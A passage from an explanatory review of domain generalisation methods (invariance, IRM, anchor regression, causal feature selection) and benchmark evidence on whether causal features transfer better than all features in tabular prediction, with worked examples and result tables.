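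If analysts know the causal graph, they may be able to find an invariant set without testing subsets. They make a selection diagram by adding a point to the graph to represent the change of domain and drawing an arrow from it to each variable whose mechanism may differ. A set of features is invariant if it blocks every path between the added point and the outcome. Including a variable blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable, in which case including it opens the path.

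In the glucose example, price changes and glucose both have arrows into spending. Including spending as a feature opens the path between price changes and glucose and makes the feature set unstable, while weight alone is safe. If only the distribution of weight can change, the arrow from the change goes into weight instead, and analysts can use spending too, as long as they also include weight.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give an example in which this knowledge is worth more than a restriction to causes. A yes-or-no outcome depends on ten causes and on a hidden factor that flips it 20% of the time. One feature reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly in the two training domains but is useless in deployment. Another is an effect of the outcome, and copies it 90% of the time in every domain. The error rates were:

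| Features used | First training domain | Second training domain | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and the unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

This does not contradict the worst-case theorem, because the theorem allows for domains in which the effect no longer tracks the outcome, whereas the diagram rules them out. The conclusion therefore depends on the diagram being correct. When the diagram and the data do not determine a model's error in deployment, Jalaldoust and colleagues calculate the largest error consistent with both.

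Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, keep variables with unstable mechanisms rather than discarding them, but predict as if someone had set their values from outside. This removes the arrows into those variables from the graph. In the glucose example, the model can then no longer infer glucose from spending. But if an unstable variable also causes something else in the model, the prediction can still use that effect. Analysts cannot always estimate this altered distribution from the data, and when they can't, they need another set of features.

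### Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation

Choosing subsets makes little sense for images, where no single pixel is a cause. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search with a training objective. The model first computes a representation Φ of the inputs and then applies a predictor w to it. With R_e as the average error in domain e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

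minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(·∘Φ) in every domain e.

In other words, the same predictor must be the best one for the representation in every training domain. This is hard to compute, so in practice analysts fix w at 1 and minimise

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero when making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error in that domain. When λ is zero, the objective is ordinary ERM, except that it may weight the domains differently.

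Risk extrapolation, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2021), has a simpler penalty. The main version of the method minimises Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_e), where R_e is the error in training domain e and the variance is taken across those domains. A large β forces the errors to be nearly equal. The reasoning is that errors that are nearly equal across the training domains should also stay close to each other in somewhat more extreme domains.

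Both objectives can go wrong even with unlimited data. Here are the linear models they select in the glucose example when the penalties are strong enough to reach zero:

| Method | Weight coefficient | Spending coefficient | Error in A | Error in B | Error with free treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.63 |
| IRM | −0.44 | 0.62 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 3.46 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.50 |
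| Weight only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The IRM solution is absurd because it predicts lower glucose for heavier people at a given level of spending. Yet it meets the constraint exactly, since no rescaling of its predictions would reduce its error in either country. Its total error is also lower than that of weight alone, at 1.82 compared with 2.00. Risk extrapolation avoids this solution because its errors in A and B are unequal, but it finds a different mix of weight and spending with equal errors in both countries. If analysts added the country with free treatment to the training data, both methods would select weight alone.

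Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) prove a general result of this kind for classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, some features have the same relation to the outcome in every domain, and d others have averages that depend on both the outcome and the domain. If the representation is linear and there are more than d training domains, IRM drops the unstable features, under mild conditions. With d domains or fewer, IRM can combine the unstable features into a quantity that looks stable in training, and using it gives a lower training error than the truly invariant predictor. This is possible because each training domain adds one equation that the d weights of the combination must satisfy, and a solution exists when there are d equations or fewer. The threshold depends on the model. In the glucose example, which is a regression, IRM fails with two domains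 and one unstable feature, even though it has more domains than unstable features.

The problem is more serious for nonlinear representations. A model can nearly satisfy the constraint and behave like the invariant predictor on the training domains, but act like ERM in a sufficiently different domain. Checking the penalty on training data would not reveal this. Zuo and Wang note that methods based on invariance also often fail to beat ERM on real data.

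### Anchor regression

The worst-case theorem protects against shifts of any size. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues introduced in *Anchor Regression* (2021), lets analysts choose how large a shift to prepare for. An anchor is a variable that explains differences between parts of the training data, and the simplest anchor is a label for the domain. Let r = Y − X·b be the residual of a linear model with coefficients b, and let r̄_e be its average in domain e. Anchor regression then minimises

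E[(r − r̄_e)²] + γ E[r̄_e²].

The first term measures errors within domains, and the second measures how far the average error in each domain is from zero. For other anchors, r̄_e becomes the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor can predict.

At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. At γ = 0 it ignores differences between domain averages. As γ grows, it puts more weight on making the average error zero in every domain, and in the limit it requires this wherever possible. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that each value of γ minimises the worst-case error over shifts in the averages up to √γ times as strong as those in training. The result assumes that the relations are linear and that new shifts work through the same channels as the old ones.

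Suppose that weight, ε and η all have variance 1, and that spending is now Z = Y + η + m, where m is a fixed charge. It is +1 in one training country and −1 in the other. The solution has a coefficient of 1/(2 + γ) on spending and (1 + γ)/(2 + γ) on weight:

| γ | Spending coefficient | Error if m = 1 | Error if m = 3 | Error if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 25.5 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.7 |
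| 9 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A setting of 9 covers changes up to three times as large as those in training. Over that range, its worst-case error is lower than that of either ordinary regression or the purely causal predictor. The causal predictor is better only for much larger changes. Analysts must still guess how large a shift to expect, since they cannot determine it from the training data.

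Anchor regression responds only to changes in averages. In the original example, prices changed the slope between glucose and spending while all the averages stayed at zero. The second term would then be zero for every b, and the method would give the same answer as ordinary regression for any γ.

### Diffusion-based search

A recent method tries to make the search over subsets feasible for larger tables without giving up on choosing individual features. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, represent a subset as a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the features. They score a mask s by

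U(s) = mean of R_e(s) + λ · Var(R_e(s)),

where R_e(s) is the validation error in domain e and λ is 0.1 by default. This is almost the objective of risk extrapolation, applied to the choice of features. The search has four stages:

1. Build a pool of about 500 candidate masks from random choices and standard selection methods such as the lasso. Features that do well on a score derived from ICP have a higher chance of entering a mask.
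2. Train a diffusion model on the pool. This is a neural network that learns to remove noise from the masks, and so learns which combinations of features are typical.
3. Train a small predictor in each domain. Then start from random masks and adjust them in 100 small steps, each of which combines a push towards typical masks, a push towards a lower U and some random noise.
4. Repeat this ten times, take the k features with the largest values in each final mask, and keep the k features that appear most often.

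ICP thus only guides the search. A feature that fails ICP's test can still end up in the final set, and there is no guarantee like the one Peters and colleagues give.

Malarkkan and colleagues compared their method with seven others on 12 public datasets, giving every method the same number of features and the same linear or logistic regression. Their method was best on all 12, and their version of ICP was second each time. On the six regression datasets, its mean squared error was 6% to 8% lower than ICP's. On four of the six classification datasets, its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.013 to 0.032 higher. The gain was far larger on the other two. For example, it scored 0.985 on a dataset of radar signals, while the other seven methods scored between 0.810 and 0.848.

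These results are weak evidence that the method finds features that transfer. Malarkkan and colleagues created the domains themselves, by splitting each dataset on chosen attributes or transforming groups of features. They also did not include a model with all the features, so the tests cannot show whether any of the eight selections was better than no selection. The figures are also inconsistent in places. For example, the full method scores 0.762 on a credit-card dataset in the main comparison but 0.725 in the test of its components.

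The component test gives mixed support for the causal part. Without the ICP scores, the mean squared error rose from 15.1 to 17.6 on Boston house prices but fell from 22.9 to 20.3 on another regression dataset, and the classification scores barely changed. Removing the diffusion model instead had a larger effect, raising the error on house prices to 36.3. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning which combinations of features are plausible, and the pool used to learn this consists largely of selections by ordinary, non-causal methods.

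## Do causal features generalise better than all available features on tabular data?

The methods in the previous section all discard some features, so they need to outperform training on every feature. Nastl and Hardt compared causal features with the full set on 16 real prediction tasks. Causal features did not give clearly better predictions in the new domain on any task.

Earlier benchmarks compared training methods rather than features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed (2020) used image datasets to compare ERM with methods designed for domain generalisation, including IRM and risk extrapolation. According to Nastl and Hardt, no method in DomainBed systematically beat ERM. Gardner and colleagues found much the same on tabular data with TableShift, the 2023 benchmark that contains the diabetes survey. Nastl and Hardt took 14 tasks from TableShift and added two others, on health-care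 use and household poverty. They varied the features as well as the training method.

### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt consulted medical and social research, government sources and a doctor, then sorted the features of each task by these rules:

- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it.
- The arguably causal set contains every causal feature. It also contains features that affect the outcome but may respond to it in turn, and features that plausibly affect it.
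- A feature is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the four causal features are education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Another 13 features are arguably causal, including body mass index, income, diet and exercise. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. The six anti-causal features include high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance. Two of the 25 features belong to none of these groups.

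The strict rule excludes some strong predictors. In the income task, only age, sex, race and place of birth count as causal. Education and occupation are excluded because income may affect both, since people need money to pay for college and those with income from investments may choose different jobs. In the hospital mortality task, the causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, while vital signs are only arguably causal.

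The table shows nine of the tasks. Its "arguably causal" column includes the causal features.

| Task | Training domain | Deployment domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | Rest of the US | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | High-school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
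| Hypertension | Normal weight or under | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Poverty | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Childhood lead | Higher-income families | Families near or below the poverty line | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |
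| Hospital mortality | Other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

### Training and selecting the models

Nastl and Hardt repeated the same procedure for each task and feature set:

1. Train many types of model, including XGBoost, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift, with 50 settings for each type.
2. For each type, keep the setting with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains. No deployment data enter this choice.
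3. Measure the accuracy of the selected models on new cases from the training and deployment domains.
4. Discard models that do worse in-domain than always guessing the more common outcome. Of the rest, keep those that no other model beats on both measures. These form the Pareto frontier for the feature set.

Eight of the 16 tasks have enough data from at least two training domains to use methods such as IRM. Nastl and Hardt trained 23 types of model on those tasks and 12 on the other eight, which makes 3 × 8 × (23 + 12) × 50 = 42,000 models for the three main feature sets. They trained about 460,000 more for further tests.

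To stay compatible with TableShift, Nastl and Hardt also included the best pair of accuracies that Gardner and colleagues had observed. Those earlier models used the standard features, so only the full set gained an extra candidate, which slightly favours it.

### Main results

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features have the highest accuracy in-domain and out-of-domain, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
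| Arguably causal features do at least as well as causal features on both, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with causal features essentially guess the more common outcome | 7 of 16 |
| All features have a significantly smaller shift gap than causal features | 7 of 16 |
| All features and arguably causal features have indistinguishable shift gaps | 15 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improves out-of-domain accuracy | 5 of 5 |
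| IRM and similar methods beat ordinary models with arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |
| Invariant causal prediction (ICP) returns any causal parents | 1 of 6 |

"Up to error bars" means that the full feature set may be tied with a causal set on some tasks. The hospital mortality data cover 23,944 cases, and the in-domain test set is a tenth of the cases from the training domain, so it has fewer than 2,400. If a model is right 95% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that test set extends at least 0.9 percentage points either side. The diabetes data have more than 1.4 million records, so much smaller differences are detectable.

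The full set's advantage also varies a lot between tasks. On diabetes, XGBoost with all the features beat a majority guess by less than one point, so even a causal set with no useful information would have trailed it by less than a point. Features can make more difference on the income task, where Nastl and Hardt's chart of in-domain accuracy spans at least ten points, compared with about one for diabetes.

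Majority guessing also distorts the shift gap, as it did for diabetes. Its accuracy falls by 21.6 points in deployment for poverty but rises by 4.0 points for health-care use. Hospital mortality was the only task in which models using causal features clearly lost less accuracy than models using all features. The causal-feature models did so by predicting the majority outcome, so the result is not evidence that causal features had a more stable relation to mortality.

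The arguably causal set is the larger of the two causal selections and has more predictive power, so comparing it with the full set is more informative. These two sets had indistinguishable shift gaps in 15 tasks. The tests therefore detected no gain in stability from removing the features that experts considered non-causal, and removing them never made the models clearly more accurate.

Anti-causal features alone did no better in-domain than a majority guess in any of the five tasks that had them, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-domain. Surprisingly, adding them to causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five.

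Part of this may be because a classifier that aims for accuracy predicts diabetes only when it estimates the risk to be above 50%. In the invented figures for label shift, high blood pressure raises an average person's risk from 10% to 20%, which does not change the prediction. But if someone's other answers already indicate a risk of 35%, high blood pressure would raise it to about 55%, which does change the prediction. This assumes that blood pressure is unrelated to those answers once the diagnosis is known. So a feature that doesn't improve accuracy by itself can still improve it when combined with others.

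### Causal training methods and causal discovery

IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods usually scored between ordinary models trained on causal features and ordinary models trained on arguably causal ones. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found a representation similar to the experts' selection or may just have had low predictive power, but it is impossible to tell which from accuracy figures.

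Algorithms that try to discover causes from data did no better. ICP returned parents only for unemployment. Unmeasured parents may explain some of the failures. With very large samples, the invariance test can also reject a subset over a tiny difference. Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, test which variables are independent of each other given the rest. PC returned parents in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. Both named high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, though Nastl and Hardt class it as an effect. In a preliminary trial on 1,000 people, the only cause of unemployment that a newer algorithm found was being born in South Dakota.

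In every case where ICP, PC or FCI did return some features, the arguably causal set performed at least as well on both measures.

### Robustness checks and the ASSISTments exception

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying one feature could have produced the result. They retrained the models after removing each causal feature in turn, and again after adding excluded features one at a time to the arguably causal set. None of the reduced causal sets beat the full set out-of-domain, except in the ASSISTments task. The enlarged sets did as well as the original arguably causal set or better.

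They then drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks, leaving out the two intensive-care tasks with 7,491 features. Again, no subset significantly beat the full set except in ASSISTments. These draws cover a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, since the 23 income features alone have about 8 million. They would still have a good chance of exposing a single very harmful feature, because many of the random subsets would omit it.

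The task in ASSISTments is to predict whether a student using an online tutoring tool will answer a question correctly on the first attempt. Every subset of features that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. Skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others, but dropping it improved accuracy in the new schools.

Nastl and Hardt found that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the ten deployment schools, but they do not explain the exception. One possible cause is poor overlap. If students at the new schools practise skills that are rare in the training data, the model's estimates for those skills are based on few answers, and it may predict better from other facts about the question. Another possible cause is conditional shift, because a skill that one school has taught thoroughly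 may be new to students elsewhere. In either case, the exception does not favour causal selection, which would have kept the harmful feature.

### Objections to the design

The causal sets are guesses by experts, and the records may lack important causes. This is a serious limitation if the study is meant to test the theory of invariance, which assumes that analysts have measured every causal parent. Nastl and Hardt accept that their sets are approximations and that hidden common causes may remain. They say their results do not contradict the theory, but suggest that its assumptions seldom hold in data like these. They use the arguably causal sets and the one-feature checks to guard against errors in sorting features. However, the one-feature checks cover only one error at a time, and a set of 4 causal features out of 25 could easily omit several real causes.

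The objection matters less for an analyst choosing features, who will also have to rely on expert judgement and incomplete records, so the study tests the procedure that people could actually follow. Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods now need to provide real datasets on which these methods succeed. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) argues that causal constraints can improve predictions when the correlations among the inputs change. That benefit depends on the constraints helping the model learn the true causal structure.

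A second difficulty is that the causal set can be much smaller than the full set, so it would be expected to predict less well whatever its causal status. For death in hospital, five features are compared with 7,491. The arguably causal sets partly answer this objection, but some are too close to the full set to provide much of a test. For sepsis, the two differ by one feature out of 40. Tasks such as income (15 of 23 features), voting (36 of 54) and college degree completion (34 of 118) are better tests, and the arguably causal set did not clearly outperform the full set on any of these either.

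Comparing each causal set with random subsets of the same size would separate the effect of choosing causal features from the effect of using fewer features. If five causal features transferred better than most random sets of five, causal knowledge would still help an analyst who can collect only a few variables. Nastl and Hardt used their random subsets mainly to look for one that beat the full set, so their conclusions do not settle this question.

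When an outcome is rare, a model can score high accuracy by always predicting that it won't occur. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people who have the outcome and the accuracy among those who do not, so that always guessing the majority scores 50%. They report that their findings still hold. But balanced accuracy is also computed from yes-or-no predictions, so a model that predicts diabetes only when the estimated risk exceeds 50% will still miss most cases, whichever features it has. A measure of how well the model ranks people by risk would show more of the information in each feature set.

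These checks cannot show whether the benchmark's 16 domain shifts are the kind under which causal features should remain predictive.

### Tabular foundation models under shift

Newer models might remove the shift gap through better training, without any feature selection. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are neural networks pretrained on very large numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. They take the training cases as context and predict the outcome for new cases without further fitting.

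*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on three TableShift tasks: voting, childhood lead and home-equity loan repayment. Performance was measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it. The reported shift gaps ranged from −0.003 to −0.060. Models that ranked people better in-domain also tended to do so out-of-domain, as Gardner and colleagues had found for older models.

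The study is small, and parts of it are inconsistent. Loza and colleagues state that every model did worse out-of-domain on every task, but also that some gaps favoured the deployment domain. They found the largest losses on the childhood lead task, yet elsewhere they call label shift the most important type of shift and associate it with the loan task. The loan task has only 278 in-domain test cases, so an ROC-AUC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03. They also compare models pretrained on real tables with models pretrained on synthetic ones, but place TabFM in the real-data group while describing its training data as synthetic. The safest conclusion is that these models do not remove the shift gap. The study included no tree-based models or causal feature sets, so we cannot tell from the results whether either would have done better.

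*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2 on 14 datasets with distribution shifts, seven of them ordinary tables and seven derived from images or text. Accuracy losses ranged from negligible to catastrophic.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) includes TabPFN scores for data labelled AZ, MA and MI, apparently three US states. "Worst group" is the score for the subgroup on which the model does worst:

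| Training data | Test data | Average score, same state | Average score, new state | Worst group, same state | Worst group, new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZ | MA | 78.2 | 78.0 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| MA | MI | 83.0 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 71.9 |
| MI | AZ | 77.7 | 76.8 | 63.5 | 59.1 |

Scores fell by an average of 1.5 points when the model was applied to a new state. The gap between the average score and the worst group's score was far larger, at about 13 points within states and 14 across them, so an average over a whole domain can hide a large failure for some of the people in it. A newer version, TabPFN-3.5, averaged 78.3 in new states, almost the same as the older version's 78.2.

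The broadest comparison is BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets introduced in *Beyond IID* (2026). It ranks 11 models, including three foundation models, and splits each dataset to match its intended use. Some splits are random, while others test on later periods or on groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country. Foundation models did best on small datasets and random splits, and remained competitive on later periods with up to 100,000 training rows. Tree-based models and other neural networks beat them on new groups and on very large datasets.

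Testing on new groups is the closest match to domain generalisation, so a foundation model's lead on ordinary benchmarks is a poor reason to expect it to transfer well. The comparison somewhat favours the older models, because their results include versions with tuned settings and combined predictions, while the foundation models ran without fitting to each dataset. It also ranks models rather than feature sets.

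Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, did compare feature sets for foundation models, though without any shift between training and test data. The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a model has these features, the remaining ones add no information about the outcome. Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 synthetic tasks with 1,000 cases and between 40 and 1,000 features each, so they knew the true boundary. They compared models trained on the boundary alone with models trained on everything:

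| Model | Median reduction in error from using only the true boundary |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Ordinary neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | 18% |
| TabPFN | 12% |
| XGBoost | 4% |
| Lasso | 2% |

The lasso and XGBoost gained little because they already do much of the feature selection themselves. The foundation models gained more, so they do not fully ignore irrelevant columns. But the benefit mostly disappeared when Wan and colleagues had to estimate the boundary from data. With 200 features, the most reliable of their three estimators improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks and TabPFN in only 37.4%. Another estimator never improved TabPFN in more than 5% of tasks.

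Wrongly dropping a feature usually did more damage than wrongly keeping one. Wan and colleagues explain this with linear regression on normally distributed inputs. If k features are sufficient and the analyst uses F features that include them, the expected extra error is

σ²F/(n − F − 1) − σ²k/(n − k − 1),

where n is the number of training cases and σ² is the noise variance. This cost shrinks towards zero as n grows, whereas the error from a missing feature remains. With 1,000 cases, 200 features and a boundary of 20, the unnecessary features add about 23% of the noise variance. The diabetes survey is at the other extreme. Even if its four causal features were sufficient, keeping the other 21 would add only about 0.002% with a million training cases.

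## Why do non-causal features often help in new conditions?

The main explanation for results like those of Nastl and Hardt is that records leave out some causes of the outcome, and other variables carry information about those missing causes. A model restricted to the measured causes loses that information. It can also lose the stability that causal features were chosen to provide, because the relation between the outcome and its measured causes can change between domains even when the outcome's mechanism stays the same.

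### Unmeasured causes

Split the causal parents of Y into the measured ones, C, and the unmeasured ones, U. Zuo and Wang write the relation in domain e as

P_e(Y | C) = ∫ P(Y | C, U) P_e(U | C) dU.

As in the earlier formula for dropped features, the first factor is the same everywhere and the second can differ between domains. In the invented table of conditional shift, U was family history. Class size may be a real example, since Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee much more than in California. Unmeasured circumstances, perhaps the supply of good teachers, could produce that difference without any change in how children learn.

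Measured causes can also be proxies for other variables, as smoking was for age in an earlier example. Zuo and Wang warn that forcing a known cause into every model can therefore make predictions worse.

Non-causal variables can recover some of the missing information. Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time and suggested why some removals lowered out-of-domain accuracy:

| Task | Non-causal feature that helped | What it may stand for |
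|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | State of residence | Socio-economic conditions |
| Sepsis | Hospital | The kinds of patients each hospital serves |
| Income | Year of the survey | The state of the economy |
| Income | Insurance through an employer | Economic and social surroundings |
| Voting | Opinions on abortion, religion and gun control | Groups with a stronger or weaker sense of civic duty |

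These are guesses after the fact, but they fit the way the tasks split the data. The sepsis task splits patients by length of stay in intensive care, and the hypertension task splits people by body mass index. Neither split directly changes the relationship between a hospital or state and the conditions it is a proxy for. A split by hospital or state could have made the same features useless.

Effects of the outcome, such as symptoms of a disease, can improve predictions even if analysts have measured every cause, because they also reflect variation in the outcome that the causes do not explain. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin cancer. If training and deployment patients differ in skin tone, some symptoms become unreliable, but any that do not shift are still worth using alongside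 the causes.

### A proxy that helps or hurts

Zuo and Wang work out the trade-off in a model with a measured cause C₂, an unmeasured cause C₁ and a proxy X:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y and X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X.

The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X has no effect on Y, but X + C₂ = C₁ + ε_X, so adding X and C₂ gives a noisy measurement of the missing cause, C₁.

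Suppose that analysts fit linear models to plenty of undisturbed data. With C₂ alone, the best prediction of Y is C₂ itself. This leaves a residual of C₁ + ε_Y, so the mean squared error is 2. With both features, the best guess of C₁ is half the noisy reading, because the signal and the noise in it have equal variance. The prediction becomes

C₂ + ½(X + C₂) = 1.5C₂ + 0.5X.

The residual is now ½C₁ + ε_Y − ½ε_X, and the error is ¼ + 1 + ¼ = 1.5.

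If the analysts keep these two models and the deployment domain differs in one respect, the errors are:

| Change in deployment | Error with C₂ | Error with C₂ and X | When X hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | Never |
| Extra noise of variance v on X | 2 | 1.5 + v/4 | v above 2 |
| Shift of d in the mean of X alone | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 | d above 1.4 |
| Shift of d in the mean of C₁ | 2 + d² | 1.5 + d²/4 | Never |
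| Extra noise on C₂ | 2 | 1.5 | Never |

A shift in C₁ increases the error of the causal model more than that of the larger model, which also uses X. If the mean of C₁ rises by 2, Y rises by 2 on average while C₂ does not change, and the causal model's error goes from 2 to 6. X rises with C₁, so the larger model captures half of the increase in Y, and its error only goes from 1.5 to 2.5. The causal model is then both less accurate and less stable, even though the equation for Y has not changed. If X instead gains extra noise of variance 8, the causal model's error stays at 2 while the larger model's rises to 3.5.

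Zuo and Wang plot different values because they fit both models to pooled data from 60 training domains, most of them disturbed. This lowers the coefficient on X to about 0.46 and raises the training average of C₁. By their formulas, the proxy then increases the error only if the extra noise on X has a variance above about 3.9. Over 60 test domains, the average error was 3.38 with C₂ alone and 2.29 with both features. That advantage depends on the mix of shifts, since only a third of the domains had extra noise on X. In that third, the formulas give an average error of 2.44 for C₂ alone and 2.78 for both.

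Searching for an invariant set does not solve the problem. If the mean of C₁ varies between the training domains, the expected outcome given any subset of the two features also varies, and a sufficiently powerful test rejects every subset. Predicting the training average instead does worse in every domain than using C₂ alone. Zuo and Wang found a similar result when they predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as a domain. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset, and predicting the average gave a mean squared error of 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four variables.

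### The price of worst-case protection

The worst-case theorem supports using only causal parents because they are safe against shifts of any size, but this choice reduces accuracy when shifts are mild. In the example above, dropping X adds 0.5 to the error wherever X is undisturbed, though keeping X can add far more in a single domain because v has no upper limit.

Whether X is worth keeping then depends on how often large disturbances occur and how much a single failure matters. Suppose X is undisturbed in 19 domains out of 20 and has extra noise of variance 20 in the other. The model with X has an error of 6.5 in the disturbed domain, but its average error over all 20 is 1.75, compared with 2 for the causal model. X is therefore worth keeping if the goal is average accuracy, but not if a failure in any one domain would be unacceptable.

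In an early version of *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) argue that protecting against arbitrarily large disturbances is too conservative, because disturbances are rarely that large in practice.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, offer an adjustable level of protection, as anchor regression does, but for two training domains and without assuming that a linear causal model generated the data. Their linear predictor with coefficients b minimises

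½(R₁(b) + R₂(b)) + (γ/2)D(b),

where R₁ and R₂ are its errors in the two domains. D(b) is a penalty, never negative, built from the differences between the domains in the squares and products of the variables. Berarducci and colleagues prove that this sum equals the predictor's worst-case error over a set of possible domains, and that the set widens as γ grows. At γ = 0 the method is ordinary regression on the pooled data.

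Suppose one training domain is undisturbed and the other has extra noise of variance 2 on X. D(b) is then twice the square of the coefficient on X, and each γ covers extra noise with a variance of up to 1 + γ. The resulting errors are:

| γ | Coefficient on X | No extra noise | v = 2 | v = 8 | v = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 2.44 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
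| 9 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The predictor with γ = 3 remains more accurate than the causal one until v exceeds 10. Shrinking the coefficient on the proxy gives most of the benefit of protection, and removing the proxy altogether helps more only when shifts are extreme.

Even this much protection does not always help on real data. When Zuo and Wang tuned anchor regression on held-out training days in the bike data, the best setting was always γ = 1, which is ordinary regression. For predicting income across US states, it was always 0.5, which puts less weight on differences between domains than ordinary regression does. But this kind of tuning can only show whether protection helps against shifts that already occur within the training data.

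Nastl and Hardt ran synthetic experiments to see how strong a shift must be before causal features predict best. They generated data from a known causal graph, using either linear relations with random weights or random neural networks, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. They trained classifiers on 1,000 cases to predict whether the target was above zero, then tested the classifiers on 1,000 cases after shifting the target, the features or the confounders by 0 to 10.

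Models with all the features had the best out-of-domain accuracy unless a strong shift occurred only in the effects of the target, in which case models with only causal features did better. This agrees with the algebra above. When the target shifts, its effects shift with it, so a model that includes them can partly follow the change. If only the effects shift, they become misleading, but including them still helps until the error they add exceeds the error they remove. In the regression example, a shift in the mean of X became harmful at about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. This threshold doesn't apply to classifiers, which lose accuracy only when a prediction crosses the cut-off.

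The illustrative experiments use randomly drawn mechanisms, so they cannot show how common strong shifts in effects are in practice. Kostin and colleagues prove a compatible result for linear models with a small labelled sample from the deployment domain. In that setting, causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

### When the best classifier carries over

Nastl and Hardt also suggest an explanation that does not depend on missing causes. They remark that if all domains are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the lowest possible error in one domain also has the lowest possible error in every other. Because standard models often come close to this optimum on tabular data, they say, analysts should approximate the best predictor on all available features. They do not prove the remark about reweighting, and whether it is true depends on what determines the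 weights.

Suppose first that the weights depend only on the inputs, so that the deployment distribution is Q(x, y) = w(x)P(x, y) with w(x) > 0. Then

Q(y | x) = w(x)P(x, y) / Σ_y′ w(x)P(x, y′) = P(y | x),

because w(x) cancels. This is covariate shift with overlap, so the best classifier is the same in both domains.

If the weights also depend on the outcome, they no longer cancel. For a yes-or-no outcome,

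Q(1 | x) / Q(0 | x) = [w(x, 1) / w(x, 0)] × [P(1 | x) / P(0 | x)].

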